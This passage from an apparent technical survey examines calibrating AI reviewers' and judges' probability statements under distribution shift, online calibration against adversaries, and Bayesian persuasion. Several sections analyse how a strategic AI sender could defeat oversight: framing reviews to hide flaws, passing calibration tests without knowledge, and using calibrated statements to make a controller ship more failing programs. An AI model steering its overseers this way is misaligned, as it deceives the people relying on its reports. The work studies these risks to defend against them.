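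At even prior odds, temperature scaling is the same as the tempering described earlier, with an exponent of 1/T, or 0.28 here. All three corrections output probabilities at the log's base rate, so the controller must still convert them to odds and divide by the base-rate odds to get a likelihood ratio. Half of the logged programs passed, so the base-rate odds are 1 and Platt's 0.39 gives a ratio of 0.39/0.61, or about 0.64. Because this ratio is below 1, the controller should lower its probability when this reviewer states 0.75.

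Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope leave AUROC unchanged. AUROC depends only on whether the good or the bad program in each pair has the higher score, with ties counting half. If g is strictly increasing, then g(s) > g(s′) exactly when s > s′, so every comparison stays the same. In the example, AUROC remains 0.75 under both corrections. Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing, and the tie it creates raises AUROC by 0.0025 on this log, though such ties can lower it on new data. A negative Platt slope would reverse the ranking, which helps only when a reviewer's approvals are evidence that the work is bad.

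A good fit on the log does not guarantee calibration on new cases. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, study which corrections bring stated probabilities close to the true frequencies for any data distribution, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the log. They prove that temperature and Platt scaling cannot guarantee this, even with unlimited data. If the scores are continuous, these methods give almost every case a different output, so an engineer cannot group cases with the same output and count how often the outcome occurs.

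Histogram binning can guarantee a limit on calibration error. It sorts scores into a fixed number of bins and replaces each score with the observed frequency of the outcome in its bin. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, a bin with 185 outcomes has an observed frequency within 0.10 of its true frequency, with 95% confidence. With 16 outcomes, the margin is 0.34.

### Reusing old outcomes after a covariate shift

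Under a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but each full input x keeps its chance of a good outcome. An engineer can then reweight the log until its mix matches the target. Let w(x) = P_t(x)/P_s(x), the frequency of an input in the target divided by its frequency in the source. For any loss ℓ and any correction g of the score S,

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_t[\ell(g(S),Y)]&=\sum_x P_t(x)\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell(g(S(x)),y)\\&=\sum_x P_s(x)\,w(x)\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell(g(S(x)),y)=\mathbb{E}_s[w(X)\,\ell(g(S),Y)]\end{aligned}$$

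Among the corrections the engineer considers, the one with the lowest weighted loss on the log therefore also has the lowest loss in the target.

In the earlier log of 100 short scripts and 100 long programs, the reviewer approved 45 good and 5 bad short scripts, and 35 good and 15 bad long programs. If 80% of new programs are long, each short script gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and each long program gets 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The weighted counts of approved programs are 18 + 56 = 74 good and 2 + 24 = 26 bad. An approved program should therefore get a 0.74 probability of being good, which is the correct value for the new mix and required no testing of new programs.

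The derivation fails if P(y|x) has changed, or if the target contains inputs that never occur in the source, because no weight exists for them. The score must also depend only on x. Even when all these conditions hold, uneven weights waste data. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of this waste. It is 147 for these 200 programs, but would be 2 if only two of the logged programs were long and all the new ones were.

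In practice the engineer has to estimate the weights, usually with a classifier trained to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. An input that the classifier rates as likely to come from the target gets a large weight.

### Estimating a new base rate

Under prior shift, if the new base rate is known, the conversion from the earlier section gives the new posteriors. If it is unknown, *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) shows how to estimate it using only the classifier's outputs on new cases.

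An older method counts verdicts and solves for the base rate π, as in the example of the lenient reviewer. If the original reviewer approves 32% of new programs, 0.2 + 0.6π = 0.32 gives π = 0.20. Saerens and colleagues instead use the EM algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

$$p^{(k)}(y\mid z_i)\propto\frac{\pi^{(k)}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\,p_{\text{old}}(y\mid z_i),\qquad \pi^{(k+1)}(y)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N p^{(k)}(y\mid z_i)$$

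The first step adjusts all N posteriors to the current guess of the base rate, and the second averages them to get the next guess. With a starting guess of 0.5, 32% of the posteriors are 0.8 and 68% are 0.2, so the next guess is 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.39. The next two rounds give 0.32 and 0.28, and the guesses settle at 0.20.

Saerens and colleagues trained a network on artificial data with equal shares of two classes, then tested it on data with different shares. When the true share of one class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the counting method estimated 18.1%. Correcting the network's outputs with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, while correcting them with the true share raised it to 94.0%.

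EM needs the old posteriors to be correct. Zhang and colleagues add that it needs full calibration for every class, and that weaker forms of calibration are not enough. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.9 and 0.1 where 0.8 and 0.2 would be correct. EM then converges to a base rate of 0.275, the solution to 0.1 + 0.8π = 0.32, while counting still gives 0.20 because it uses measured approval rates. Recalibrating on source outcomes before running EM avoids this error.

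Both methods also require that the distribution of messages about good programs, and that of messages about bad programs, stay the same. Saerens and colleagues offer a statistical test for whether the base rate has changed. In their simulation, it was significant in every run with a change and in none without. But the test assumes that nothing else changed. The lenient reviewer would also trigger it, and prior correction would then increase the error for approved programs.

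### Two worlds with the same messages

Without some assumption of this kind, no amount of unlabelled data can guarantee calibration. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* using two possible worlds. In both, every new case looks the same to the controller, but a quarter of the cases turn out well in one world and three quarters in the other. The source data are also identical, so any procedure must state the same probability q in both worlds. Its calibration errors are |q − 1/4| and |q − 3/4|, which add up to at least 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. Stating q = 1/2 makes both errors 1/4, which is the smallest worst-case error possible.

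Framing can produce such a pair of worlds. Suppose that in both worlds half of all programs are good and half of all reviews sound reassuring. In the first, reviewers write reassuring reviews for 75% of good programs and 25% of bad ones, so a program with a reassuring review passes 75% of the time. In the second, an instruction leads reviewers to play down the flaws in weak programs, and they write reassuring reviews for 25% of good programs and 75% of bad ones, so a program with a reassuring review passes 25% of the time.

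If the engineer fitted the evidence model in the first world and the controller now uses it in the second, neither label-free repair corrects the error. Reassuring reviews are equally common in both worlds, so all the importance weights are 1. Prior correction correctly gives a base rate of one half, the same as before, so it changes nothing either. The controller still states a probability of 0.75 after a reassuring review, when the correct probability is 0.25. Both repairs fail because framing changes P(z|y), which must stay fixed for prior correction to work, and thereby changes P(y|z), which must stay fixed for importance weighting on the messages to work.

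A complete reversal is an extreme case, and background knowledge reduces the possible error. By the same argument, if the true frequency could lie anywhere between two values, the smallest worst-case error that can be guaranteed is half the distance between them. In the earlier example where the controller knew the base rate and the accuracy of the check, the true frequency after a "passed" message could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.75. Stating 0.67 would then be wrong by at most about 0.08.

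An engineer can sometimes turn framing into a covariate shift by recording what causes it. If the evidence model receives the reviewer's instructions along with the review, and the log includes outcomes under both the neutral and the smoothing instruction, then a change in how often each instruction is used only changes the mix of inputs. This does not work when the instruction is new, or when the sender's strategy comes from its training and does not appear in any prompt.

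### Moving a correction from one task to another

Afrin and Shihab also tested how corrections fitted on one kind of task perform on another. Thirteen language models judged answers in eight domains: school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, two kinds of yes-or-no question, summaries, code, and questions built around common misconceptions. Each domain had 40 questions. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and stated a score from 0 to 1 for how correct the candidate answer was.

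Each transfer fits a correction for one judge on 24 answers from a source domain and tests it on 24 answers from a target domain. Another 16 target answers serve as a small labelled sample. The main experiment has 448 transfers, from eight open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters add 224, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds 56, and a repeat of the main experiment with answers from a different model adds 448. The total is 1,176. The table covers only the main experiment. A transfer counts as worse if its Brier score in the target domain is higher than that of the judge's raw statements.

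| Correction | What it uses | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | 24 source outcomes | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic | 24 source outcomes | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature | 24 source outcomes | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, pooled | Outcomes from all seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt with importance weights | 24 source outcomes, unlabelled target questions | −0.052 | 34% |
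| Platt, then EM prior correction | 24 source outcomes, unlabelled target scores | +0.023 | 49% |
| Platt | 16 target outcomes | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 target outcomes | −0.171 | 9% |

Afrin and Shihab stress the contrast between 34% harm for Platt scaling on source outcomes and 9% for temperature scaling on target outcomes, but part of this difference comes from the choice of map. For Platt scaling, using target instead of source outcomes cuts the harm from 34% to 12%, while for temperature scaling it cuts the harm only from 13% to 9%. The intervals are also wide, ranging from 18% to 48% for the 34% figure and from 0 to 24% for the 9% figure.

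Platt scaling probably transfers poorly because its parameter b encodes the source's base rate, which a temperature cannot do. In a fifth of the source fits, the slope a fell almost to zero, so the corrected probability for nearly every target answer was the source's success rate.

The judges' raw stated probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 from always stating 0.5. The best correction in the table lowers the average to 0.243. For these small judges, then, most of the benefit came from removing extreme confidence, and the corrected scores carried little information about which answers were right.

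Source-fitted Platt scaling did more harm to the stronger judge, whose original probabilities were better. For the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it made 55% of transfers worse and raised the average Brier score from 0.299 to 0.317, while Platt scaling on 16 target outcomes lowered the score by 0.118. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the source-fitted version raised the score from 0.232 to 0.284, and the target-fitted version lowered it to 0.180 without making any transfer worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the only stronger judge in this comparison, and Afrin and Shihab call the trend suggestive.

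To find out why weighting did not help, they built artificial shifts of known types from the records of the 12 open judges. The table gives the average Brier score in the target. "Ideal correction" uses the true weights or the true base rates.

| Type of shift | Platt scaling alone | With estimated correction | With ideal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate, strong | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
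| Covariate, mild | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Prior | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of domain | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

Under the strong covariate shift, answers with low scores were right 75% of the time and answers with high scores 25% of the time. Platt scaling with a non-negative slope cannot represent this pattern. The source contained mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones. Weighting recovered nearly all of the available improvement, which shows that the code worked. Under the prior shift, the correction estimated with EM recovered about a third of the available improvement.

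The conditional shift is the artificial version of framing. Afrin and Shihab kept the distribution of scores fixed but replaced each score's probability of a correct answer, η, with 1 − η. Even the ideal weights did not help, and all versions did worse than a constant prediction of 0.5.

In the real transfers, weighting failed instead because the source and target questions did not overlap. The classifier that estimated the weights used the words in the questions, and it typically separated source from target perfectly because mathematics problems and reading passages share little vocabulary. No source question could therefore stand in for a target question. Capping the largest weights, a usual step, left all the weights nearly equal, so weighted and plain Platt scaling gave the same result. The effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, but this shows only that the weights were even, not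 that the correction worked. Source and target might overlap more under another representation of the questions.

### A warning signal and its limits

Teams might hope to predict a failed transfer from the accuracy gap, the difference between the shares of right answers in the two domains. There is a sound basis for this. A correction's average calibration error is at least the gap between its average statement μ and the actual share of right answers π, since errors in opposite directions can only cancel in the averages. If the correction has the right average in the source, it follows that

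$$\text{error in target}\;\ge\;|\pi_t-\pi_s|-|\mu_t-\mu_s|$$

For example, if the share of right answers falls from 70% to 40% and the average stated probability falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the calibration error is at least 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. But a gap of zero doesn't show that the model is calibrated. The two worlds of reassuring reviews have the same base rate and the same messages, yet the same model has an error of 0 in one and 1/2 in the other.

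In the main experiment, the gap correlated weakly with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling (0.25, interval −0.09 to 0.55). With answers from the second model, the correlation was 0.09. It would have appeared to be 0.44 if Afrin and Shihab had computed the gap from the same outcomes they used to score the correction. The judge's raw Brier score on the 16 labelled target answers was a better predictor for both sets of answers.

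The paper also turns the inequality into a certificate that rejects a correction when its target error must exceed a tolerance. To allow for chance, it subtracts a margin that shrinks with the number of outcomes. With 16 outcomes in each domain and 95% confidence, the margin is about 2.7. Since no gap can exceed 1, the certificate can never reject anything, and the 16 outcomes are more useful for fitting a temperature. With 1,024 outcomes in each domain, the margin is still 0.33. In simulations with a tolerance of 0.10, the certificate rejected 13% of the corrections whose error exceeded the tolerance at 1,024 outcomes and none at 256. It never rejected a correction that was within the tolerance, but a correction it does not reject may still exceed it.

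Better probabilities did not lead to better decisions either. Afrin and Shihab had a controller accept answers with a probability of at least 0.5 and otherwise abstain, with a penalty of 0.5 for abstaining. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37%, and they report that the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728. The size of that rise is doubtful. A threshold of 0.5 suits this abstention penalty only if the penalty for accepting a wrong answer is 1, and then the average could not exceed 0.63 × 0.5 + 0.37 × 1 = 0.685 even if every accepted answer were wrong.

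A correction can improve the Brier score and still lead to worse decisions. Suppose a judge assigns every answer a 0.99 probability of being correct, and 60% are correct. Lowering that probability to 0.45 improves the Brier score from 0.39 to 0.26. But it also makes the controller abstain every time, for a loss of 0.5 per answer, whereas accepting every answer would give an average loss of 0.4.

The samples are small throughout. With 24 test answers, one or two answers can change whether a transfer counts as worse, and the 448 main transfers reuse 64 combinations of judge and domain. Two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters wrote all the answers. For the summaries, another small model determined 65% of the labels, and a stricter overlap rule matched the labels on only 32.5% of items. Temperature scaling on target outcomes still remained best or tied for best across ten splits of the data.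 No sender in the study tried to sway a judge, so the real transfers measure a change of task, and the evidence on framing comes only from the artificial conditional shift.

### Prediction sets

Researchers in a neighboring field report a set of possible answers instead of a probability. The set should contain the true answer in, say, 90% of cases, a property called coverage. The usual method, conformal prediction, uses labelled cases to score how badly each known outcome fits the model's forecast. It finds the cut-off below which about 90% of these scores fall, then includes in each new case's set every answer that scores below it. Coverage holds for new cases from the same distribution even if the model is poor, because a poor model produces larger sets.

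Coverage is weak evidence of calibration. With the example reviewer and even odds, the set {pass} after an approval and {fail} after a rejection contains the truth for 80% of programs, whether the controller states 0.8 or 0.99 after an approval. A controller that weighs a failed release against another check needs to know which probability is right. Calibration also doesn't guarantee small prediction sets. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, every case has a true probability of one half. A forecaster who states 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but any 90% set must contain both outcomes at least 80% of the time.

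Label-free guarantees face the same obstacle. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) proves that prediction sets with guaranteed 90% coverage, built without target labels or further assumptions, must in the worst case contain on average at least 90% of all possible answers. If the old labels put no limit on the new ones, then for each answer there is a possible world in which it is always true. The sets are the same in all these worlds because they are built without the new labels, so each answer has to appear in at least 90% of the sets. When the possible answers are pass and fail, the sets must contain at least 1.8 of the 2 answers on average.

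Several 2026 results recover a useful guarantee by assuming more:

| Work | What it assumes about the shift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* | Only the distribution of outcomes changes, by a known amount | Weighting kept 90% coverage in simulations; without it, coverage fell to 83.9% |
| *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction* | Base rates stay fixed and inputs of each class move a limited distance | The guaranteed coverage falls as the distance or the classifier's source loss grows |
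| *Conformal Calibration Transfer* | The model's own uncertainty reflects how much harder the target is | Restored coverage in all 11 of 328 settings where it had dropped noticeably |

*Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (Choi, 2026) predicts a number instead of a class and assumes the strength of the shift is known. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the classifier's own guesses as labels and replaces uncertain guesses with random ones, which enlarges the prediction sets. On handwritten digits with a coverage target of 80%, this method's coverage was 90% under mild distortion but 53% under the strongest. For agent messages, nobody has a bound on how much a new instruction can change the wording.

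Doula's own method would protect poorly against persuasive messages. It compares the model's uncertainty on old and new inputs and enlarges the prediction sets when the new inputs look harder. Reassuring wording makes an evidence model more certain, so the new messages would look easier and the method would leave the sets unchanged.

Target labels remove the need for such assumptions. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) derives how many are needed when coverage must hold for each class separately. Average coverage can hide a failing class. In one of the paper's image experiments, 98% of all sets contained the truth, but only 19% did for the worst class. The paper's procedure needs a minimum number of labelled cases per class before it can exclude any answer with confidence. By its formula, 90% coverage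 for both good and bad programs, with 95% confidence, requires at least 42 tested programs of each kind. If one program in five is good, an engineer has to test about 210 to find 42 good ones. Getting sets close to the smallest possible size requires more tests.

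## What a calibration record shows about a strategic sender

Recalibration on a log assumes that new cases resemble the logged ones in some respect. A controller that learns each outcome before it makes the next forecast does not need this assumption. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, even if an opponent picks the outcomes to make the forecasts look bad. The forecaster has to randomize and see the outcomes, but it needs no model of the opponent.

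### A forecaster that no opponent can defeat

The proof treats forecasting as a game. In each round the forecaster states a probability, the opponent chooses the outcome without seeing the statement, and then each side learns what the other did. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and the whole history of the game.

If a forecaster does not randomize, an opponent who knows its method can make it miscalibrated. The opponent works out the next forecast, then lets the program pass if the forecast is 0.5 or lower and makes it fail if the forecast is higher. Each stated probability then misses the observed frequency by at least 0.5. The same thing happens if the opponent sees the forecast before acting, which *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) calls a leaky forecast. A controller's forecasts are leaky in this sense if it tells a coding agent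 its current estimate of the probability of success while the agent can still decide how hard to work.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that a forecaster can stay approximately calibrated by randomizing, even against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. If the opponent had to announce its strategy first, including the odds of any random choices, the forecaster could compute the true probability of the next outcome, round it to a grid and state it, and so be calibrated up to the rounding. The minimax theorem for zero-sum games implies that the forecaster does not need the announcement. If it can keep its expected error below some level against every announced strategy, then a single randomized method keeps the expected error below that level against all of them.

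This argument does not produce the method, but Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gives an explicit one. The forecaster divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and states only their midpoints. For each midpoint it keeps count of how often the outcome occurred, and then applies two rules:

1. If the observed frequency for some midpoint lies inside that midpoint's interval, state that midpoint. An unused midpoint counts as inside.
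2. Otherwise, find two neighboring midpoints where the outcome has occurred too often for the lower one and too rarely for the upper one. State one of the two at random, each with a probability proportional to the other's error.

Such neighbors always exist when the first rule does not apply. The outcome cannot occur too rarely for the lowest interval, which starts at 0, or too often for the highest, which ends at 1, so the direction of the error must switch somewhere in between.

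With two intervals, the midpoints are 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose the forecaster has stated 0.25 for 40 programs, of which 24 passed, and 0.75 for 60 programs, of which 27 passed. A frequency inside the lower interval allows at most 20 passes, so there are 4 too many. The upper interval requires at least 30, so there are 3 too few. The forecaster therefore states 0.25 with probability 3/7 and 0.75 with probability 4/7. The table shows how the sum of the squared errors, now 4² + 3² = 25, changes:

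| Next program | If the forecast is 0.25 | If the forecast is 0.75 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 29.25 | 22.25 | 25.25 |
| Fails | 21.25 | 28.25 | 25.25 |

The average is the same for both outcomes, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing between them. An opponent who saw the random draw first could always pick the larger number in the column, and the errors would keep growing.

In the two-interval version the sum of squares grows by at most 0.25 per round on average. After 10,000 rounds it is at most 2,500 on average, which limits the two errors together to an average of about 71 passes, or 0.7% of the rounds. With m intervals and T rounds, the same reasoning gives

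$$\text{expected calibration error}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2m}+\sqrt{\frac{m}{T}}$$

The first term is half the width of an interval. The limit is 0.15 with 10 intervals and 1,000 rounds, and 0.015 with 100 intervals and a million rounds. Testing a thousand programs therefore gives a rather weak guarantee against an opponent, although the actual error may be much smaller when nobody is working against the forecaster.

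The random choice is always between neighboring midpoints, so it hides only the last digit of the forecast. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, remove the randomness by letting the forecaster state a narrow interval and scoring that interval by the endpoint closer to the outcome. For a fixed tolerance, the error beyond it then shrinks in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T in the original game. This scoring is more lenient, and a controller whose threshold falls inside the interval still has to decide what to do.

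Foster's method needs the outcome of every forecast, including forecasts for programs the controller rejected. If engineers test only the programs that ship, the counts for low-probability forecasts never change, and the guarantee no longer covers those forecasts. The method also uses only past forecasts and outcomes, not the programs or messages themselves.

### How fast the error can fall

Choosing m close to the cube root of T balances the two terms in the formula. The total error over all T rounds is then at most about 1.5 T^(2/3). Researchers did not know for more than two decades whether any method could improve on the exponent 2/3. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) lowered it by an unspecified amount, and *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) also achieved an exponent below 2/3, with an efficient algorithm.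 *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent, about 0.6629. Ignoring constant factors, this makes the bound 5% lower than T^(2/3) for a million rounds. The best known lower bound has an exponent of 0.54389, so the optimal exponent is still unknown.

A more forgiving measure, the calibration distance, has a settled rate. Qiao and Zheng (2024) study it in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*. It is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated in hindsight. Suppose a forecaster alternates between 0.50 and 0.51, and an opponent lets every program given 0.50 pass and every program given 0.51 fail. The usual calibration error is about 0.5, as bad as in the leaky case. But half of all programs pass, so moving every forecast to 0.50 would make them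 perfectly calibrated, with an average change of only 0.005.

Qiao and Zheng prove that a forecaster can keep the expected distance on the order of √T against any opponent. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, cite a 2025 algorithm that keeps it below 2√T + 1 on every sequence without randomizing. For 10,000 rounds this bound is 201, or about 0.02 per forecast. They also prove that no forecaster can improve on the order of √T. The opponent in their proof raises the chance of a pass whenever there have been more passes than the forecasts implied, and lowers it when there have been fewer. This makes it harder for the forecaster to offset past errors by shading later forecasts slightly. Independent coin flips would allow that, so they are not enough for the proof.

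The right measure depends on how the controller uses the forecasts. If a small change in probability leads to a small change in behavior, the distance is a reasonable guide. But in the example, a controller that ships any program with a forecast of 0.505 or above would ship every program that fails and none that passes, even though the forecasts are within 0.005 of perfect calibration on average.

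### Averages, patterns and groups

All these guarantees are averages over rounds, so they allow a run of bad forecasts. An agent that has been perfectly calibrated on 10,000 programs can state a probability of 0.99 for each of the next 100 and be wrong every time. Its average calibration error rises from 0 to about 0.0098, which is still within a tolerance of 0.01. If one of those 100 programs controls payments and the earlier ones were minor scripts, most of the harm does not show up in the average.

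Calibrated forecasts can also miss obvious patterns. In an example from Foster and Vohra's survey, two failures alternate with two passes forever, and the forecaster always states 0.5. The forecasts are calibrated over all rounds, and over the odd and even rounds separately, even though two failures in a row are always followed by a pass. To catch the pattern, someone has to check the rounds that follow two failures.

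Multicalibration extends this idea to groups of cases. It requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group on a list as well as overall:

$$P(Y=1\mid \hat p=p,\;X\in g)=p\quad\text{for every group } g \text{ on the list and every stated } p$$

X is the information about the case available to the controller, and p̂ is the controller's forecast. Ji and Gu cite 2018 work by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues on calibration across subpopulations. When the list includes both program lengths, a controller can no longer forecast the pooled 0.8 after every approval by the example reviewer. It has to forecast 0.9 for short scripts and 0.7 for long programs.

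The protection covers only groups named in advance. Suppose two authors each write half of the approved long programs, and one author's programs pass 90% of the time while the other's pass 50%. The forecast of 0.7 is right for the group as a whole, but too low for the first author and too high for the second, and it can stay that way unless the list of groups includes individual authors. Groups can overlap, so an engineer can add authors, languages and reviewer prompts to the same list.

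The controller must also be able to determine which groups a case belongs to when it makes the forecast. If it receives the prompt, it can identify reviews written under the new prompt, but it cannot tell which reports leave out a failed check. Multicalibration therefore helps against framing when the controller can see the cause, as with the recorded instructions in the previous section, but not when the sender's strategy is hidden.

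The amount of data is the main limit on the number of groups. Foster and Vohra describe a result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra for rules that select rounds by past outcomes and the current forecast. A forecaster can eventually be calibrated on every rule in any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, including the list of all rules a computer could carry out. This may take a long time. An earlier calculation required 185 outcomes to measure one frequency within 0.10. Twenty separate groups with ten possible forecasts each have 200 frequencies, which would require 37,000 outcomes if the cases are spread evenly. Even then, the guarantee is only that past forecasts agree with past frequencies, which implies nothing about the next case.

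### Passing the test without knowledge

Foster's rules, which protect a controller from a hostile opponent, also let a sender that sees outcomes but never opens a program become calibrated, whatever the outcomes are. If the base rate is stable, the sender can do this more easily by always stating the base rate. Training that rewards an agent only for calibration may therefore teach it to ignore the program.

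*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) proves that a large class of tests, including stricter ones, has the same weakness. A test here is any rule that accepts or rejects a forecaster based on a finite sequence of forecasts and outcomes. It should rarely reject someone who states the true probabilities. For any test that accepts such a forecaster at least 95% of the time, someone who knows nothing about how the outcomes arise can randomize their forecasts so that they pass at least 95% of the time on any sequence of outcomes.

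A one-round test shows part of the reason. When the true probability is 0.5, each outcome occurs half the time, so the test cannot reject a forecast of 0.5 after either outcome without rejecting truthful senders too often. A sender who knows nothing can therefore state 0.5 and pass. A longer test can reject this strategy, for example when the sender states 0.5 for 100 programs and 90 of them pass. The general proof again uses the minimax theorem, which shows that because a sender who knew how the outcomes arise could pass by stating the true probabilities, a single randomized strategy passes however they arise.

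Keeping the test secret does not prevent a sender from passing without knowledge. The sender can treat the unknown test as a random mixture of tests, and Foster and Vohra point out that a mixture of tests that accept the truth also accepts the truth. Longer records do not prevent this either. Shmaya proved in 2008 that a sender without knowledge can pass any test in a very broad mathematical class (the Borel tests), even when the test uses an infinite sequence of forecasts and outcomes.

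Some tests catch ignorant senders, but they need more than a calibration record. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show that when such a test rejects a forecaster, it must use predictions that depend on data not yet observed. In practice, the forecaster would submit a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible history. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test that rarely rejects the true theory and that no ignorant forecaster can reliably pass.

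Human experts seldom supply complete theories. An AI agent with fixed weights, instructions and random seed comes closer to supplying one, because an engineer can run it on invented histories and record what it would have forecast. This would remove some of the freedom that an ignorant sender relies on. But the theorems do not show how many histories the engineer would need. Also, if the vendor updates the model, the update replaces the theory.

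A proper score can separate forecasters that calibration cannot, as the first section showed, because it measures more than calibration. The Brier score is the sum of two parts:

$$B=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t (p_t-\bar y_{p_t})^2}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t (y_t-\bar y_{p_t})^2}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Here ȳ_p is the frequency of the outcome among cases with forecast p. The second part is smaller when the forecaster sorts cases into groups with similar outcomes. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every second day. The second part is 0 for a forecaster who states 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and 0.25 for one who always states 50%.

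A score of 0.25 does not prove that a sender is ignorant, however. If each outcome is a fair coin flip, nobody can expect to score better, and a test that required a lower score would reject correct forecasts. To interpret the score, the controller has to know how predictable the outcomes are, which it cannot learn from the sender's own record.

### Steering with calibrated statements

A sender can know a great deal, keep a perfect calibration record and still use its statements to get the decision it wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without evidence, she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor revealed the truth in every case, the judge would convict 30%.

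The prosecutor can do better by designing an investigation with two possible results. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones (3/7). The probability of guilt is therefore 0.5 when the result points to guilt and 0 otherwise. As forecasts, these probabilities are "50%" in 60 cases and "0%" in 40, and both are perfectly calibrated. The judge convicts 60 defendants, twice as many as under full disclosure, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

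A calibrated prosecutor can get at most 60% of defendants convicted. If a share s of defendants is convicted, each at a probability of guilt of at least 0.5, calibration implies that at least half of them are guilty, which is at least 0.5s of all defendants. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, so s can be at most 0.6. By the same argument, any calibrated sender can get acceptances in at most a share π/t of cases, where π is the base rate and t is the threshold, as long as π is below t.

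The judge gains nothing from the forecasts. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about 70% of defendants. With the forecasts, she correctly convicts 30 of every 100 defendants and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right about 70%. The Brier score nevertheless improves to 0.15, from 0.21 for always stating 30%.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor chooses the investigation openly and cannot distort or hide its result. Without such a commitment, he would be tempted to claim "50%" in every case. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a sender who privately runs any number of experiments and reveals only favorable results, and a receiver who knows that the sender does this. Under a simple condition, the sender can still do as well as one with full commitment.

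A calibration test can also replace commitment. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024), a receiver knows neither how the outcomes arise nor how the sender chooses its forecasts. As long as the sender's record is calibrated within a tolerance that shrinks over time, the receiver acts as if each forecast were correct. If the record fails the test, the sender incurs a large penalty in that round.

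In the main example, the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8. A truthful forecaster therefore states an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. Another forecaster withholds some information by stating 60% on a mix of days, two thirds of which follow a rainy day and one third a dry one. This forecast is still calibrated, since 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A forecaster who exaggerates to 100% and 0% fails the calibration test, because rain falls on only 80% of the days with a 100% forecast.

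Jain and Perchet prove that this is the general pattern when the outcomes follow a stable random process. A calibrated sender can merge cases in any proportions as long as each forecast matches the average of the cases behind it, but it cannot make its forecasts more extreme than its information. Their main theorem is that an informed sender's best long-run average payoff equals the best it could get in a one-time persuasion problem with full commitment. If the penalty for failing the calibration test is large enough, the sender does not benefit from failing it occasionally. The theorem weights all rounds equally, so it does not cover a sender that saves its one false forecast for an unusually valuable case.

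The example reviewer has the same two probabilities as the truthful weather forecaster, 0.8 and 0.2, each for half of the programs. Suppose that shipping a failing program incurs a loss of 2.5 and another check a loss of 1, so the controller ships at 0.6 or above. A reviewer that wants programs to ship can state 0.6 for all of its 0.8 cases and for half of its 0.2 cases:

| Sender | Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Brier score | Share shipped | Controller's average loss |
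|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.8 for half, 0.2 for half | 0 | 0.16 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Steering | 0.6 for three quarters, 0.2 for one quarter | 0 | 0.22 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Ignorant | 0.5 for all | 0 | 0.25 | 0% | 1.00 |

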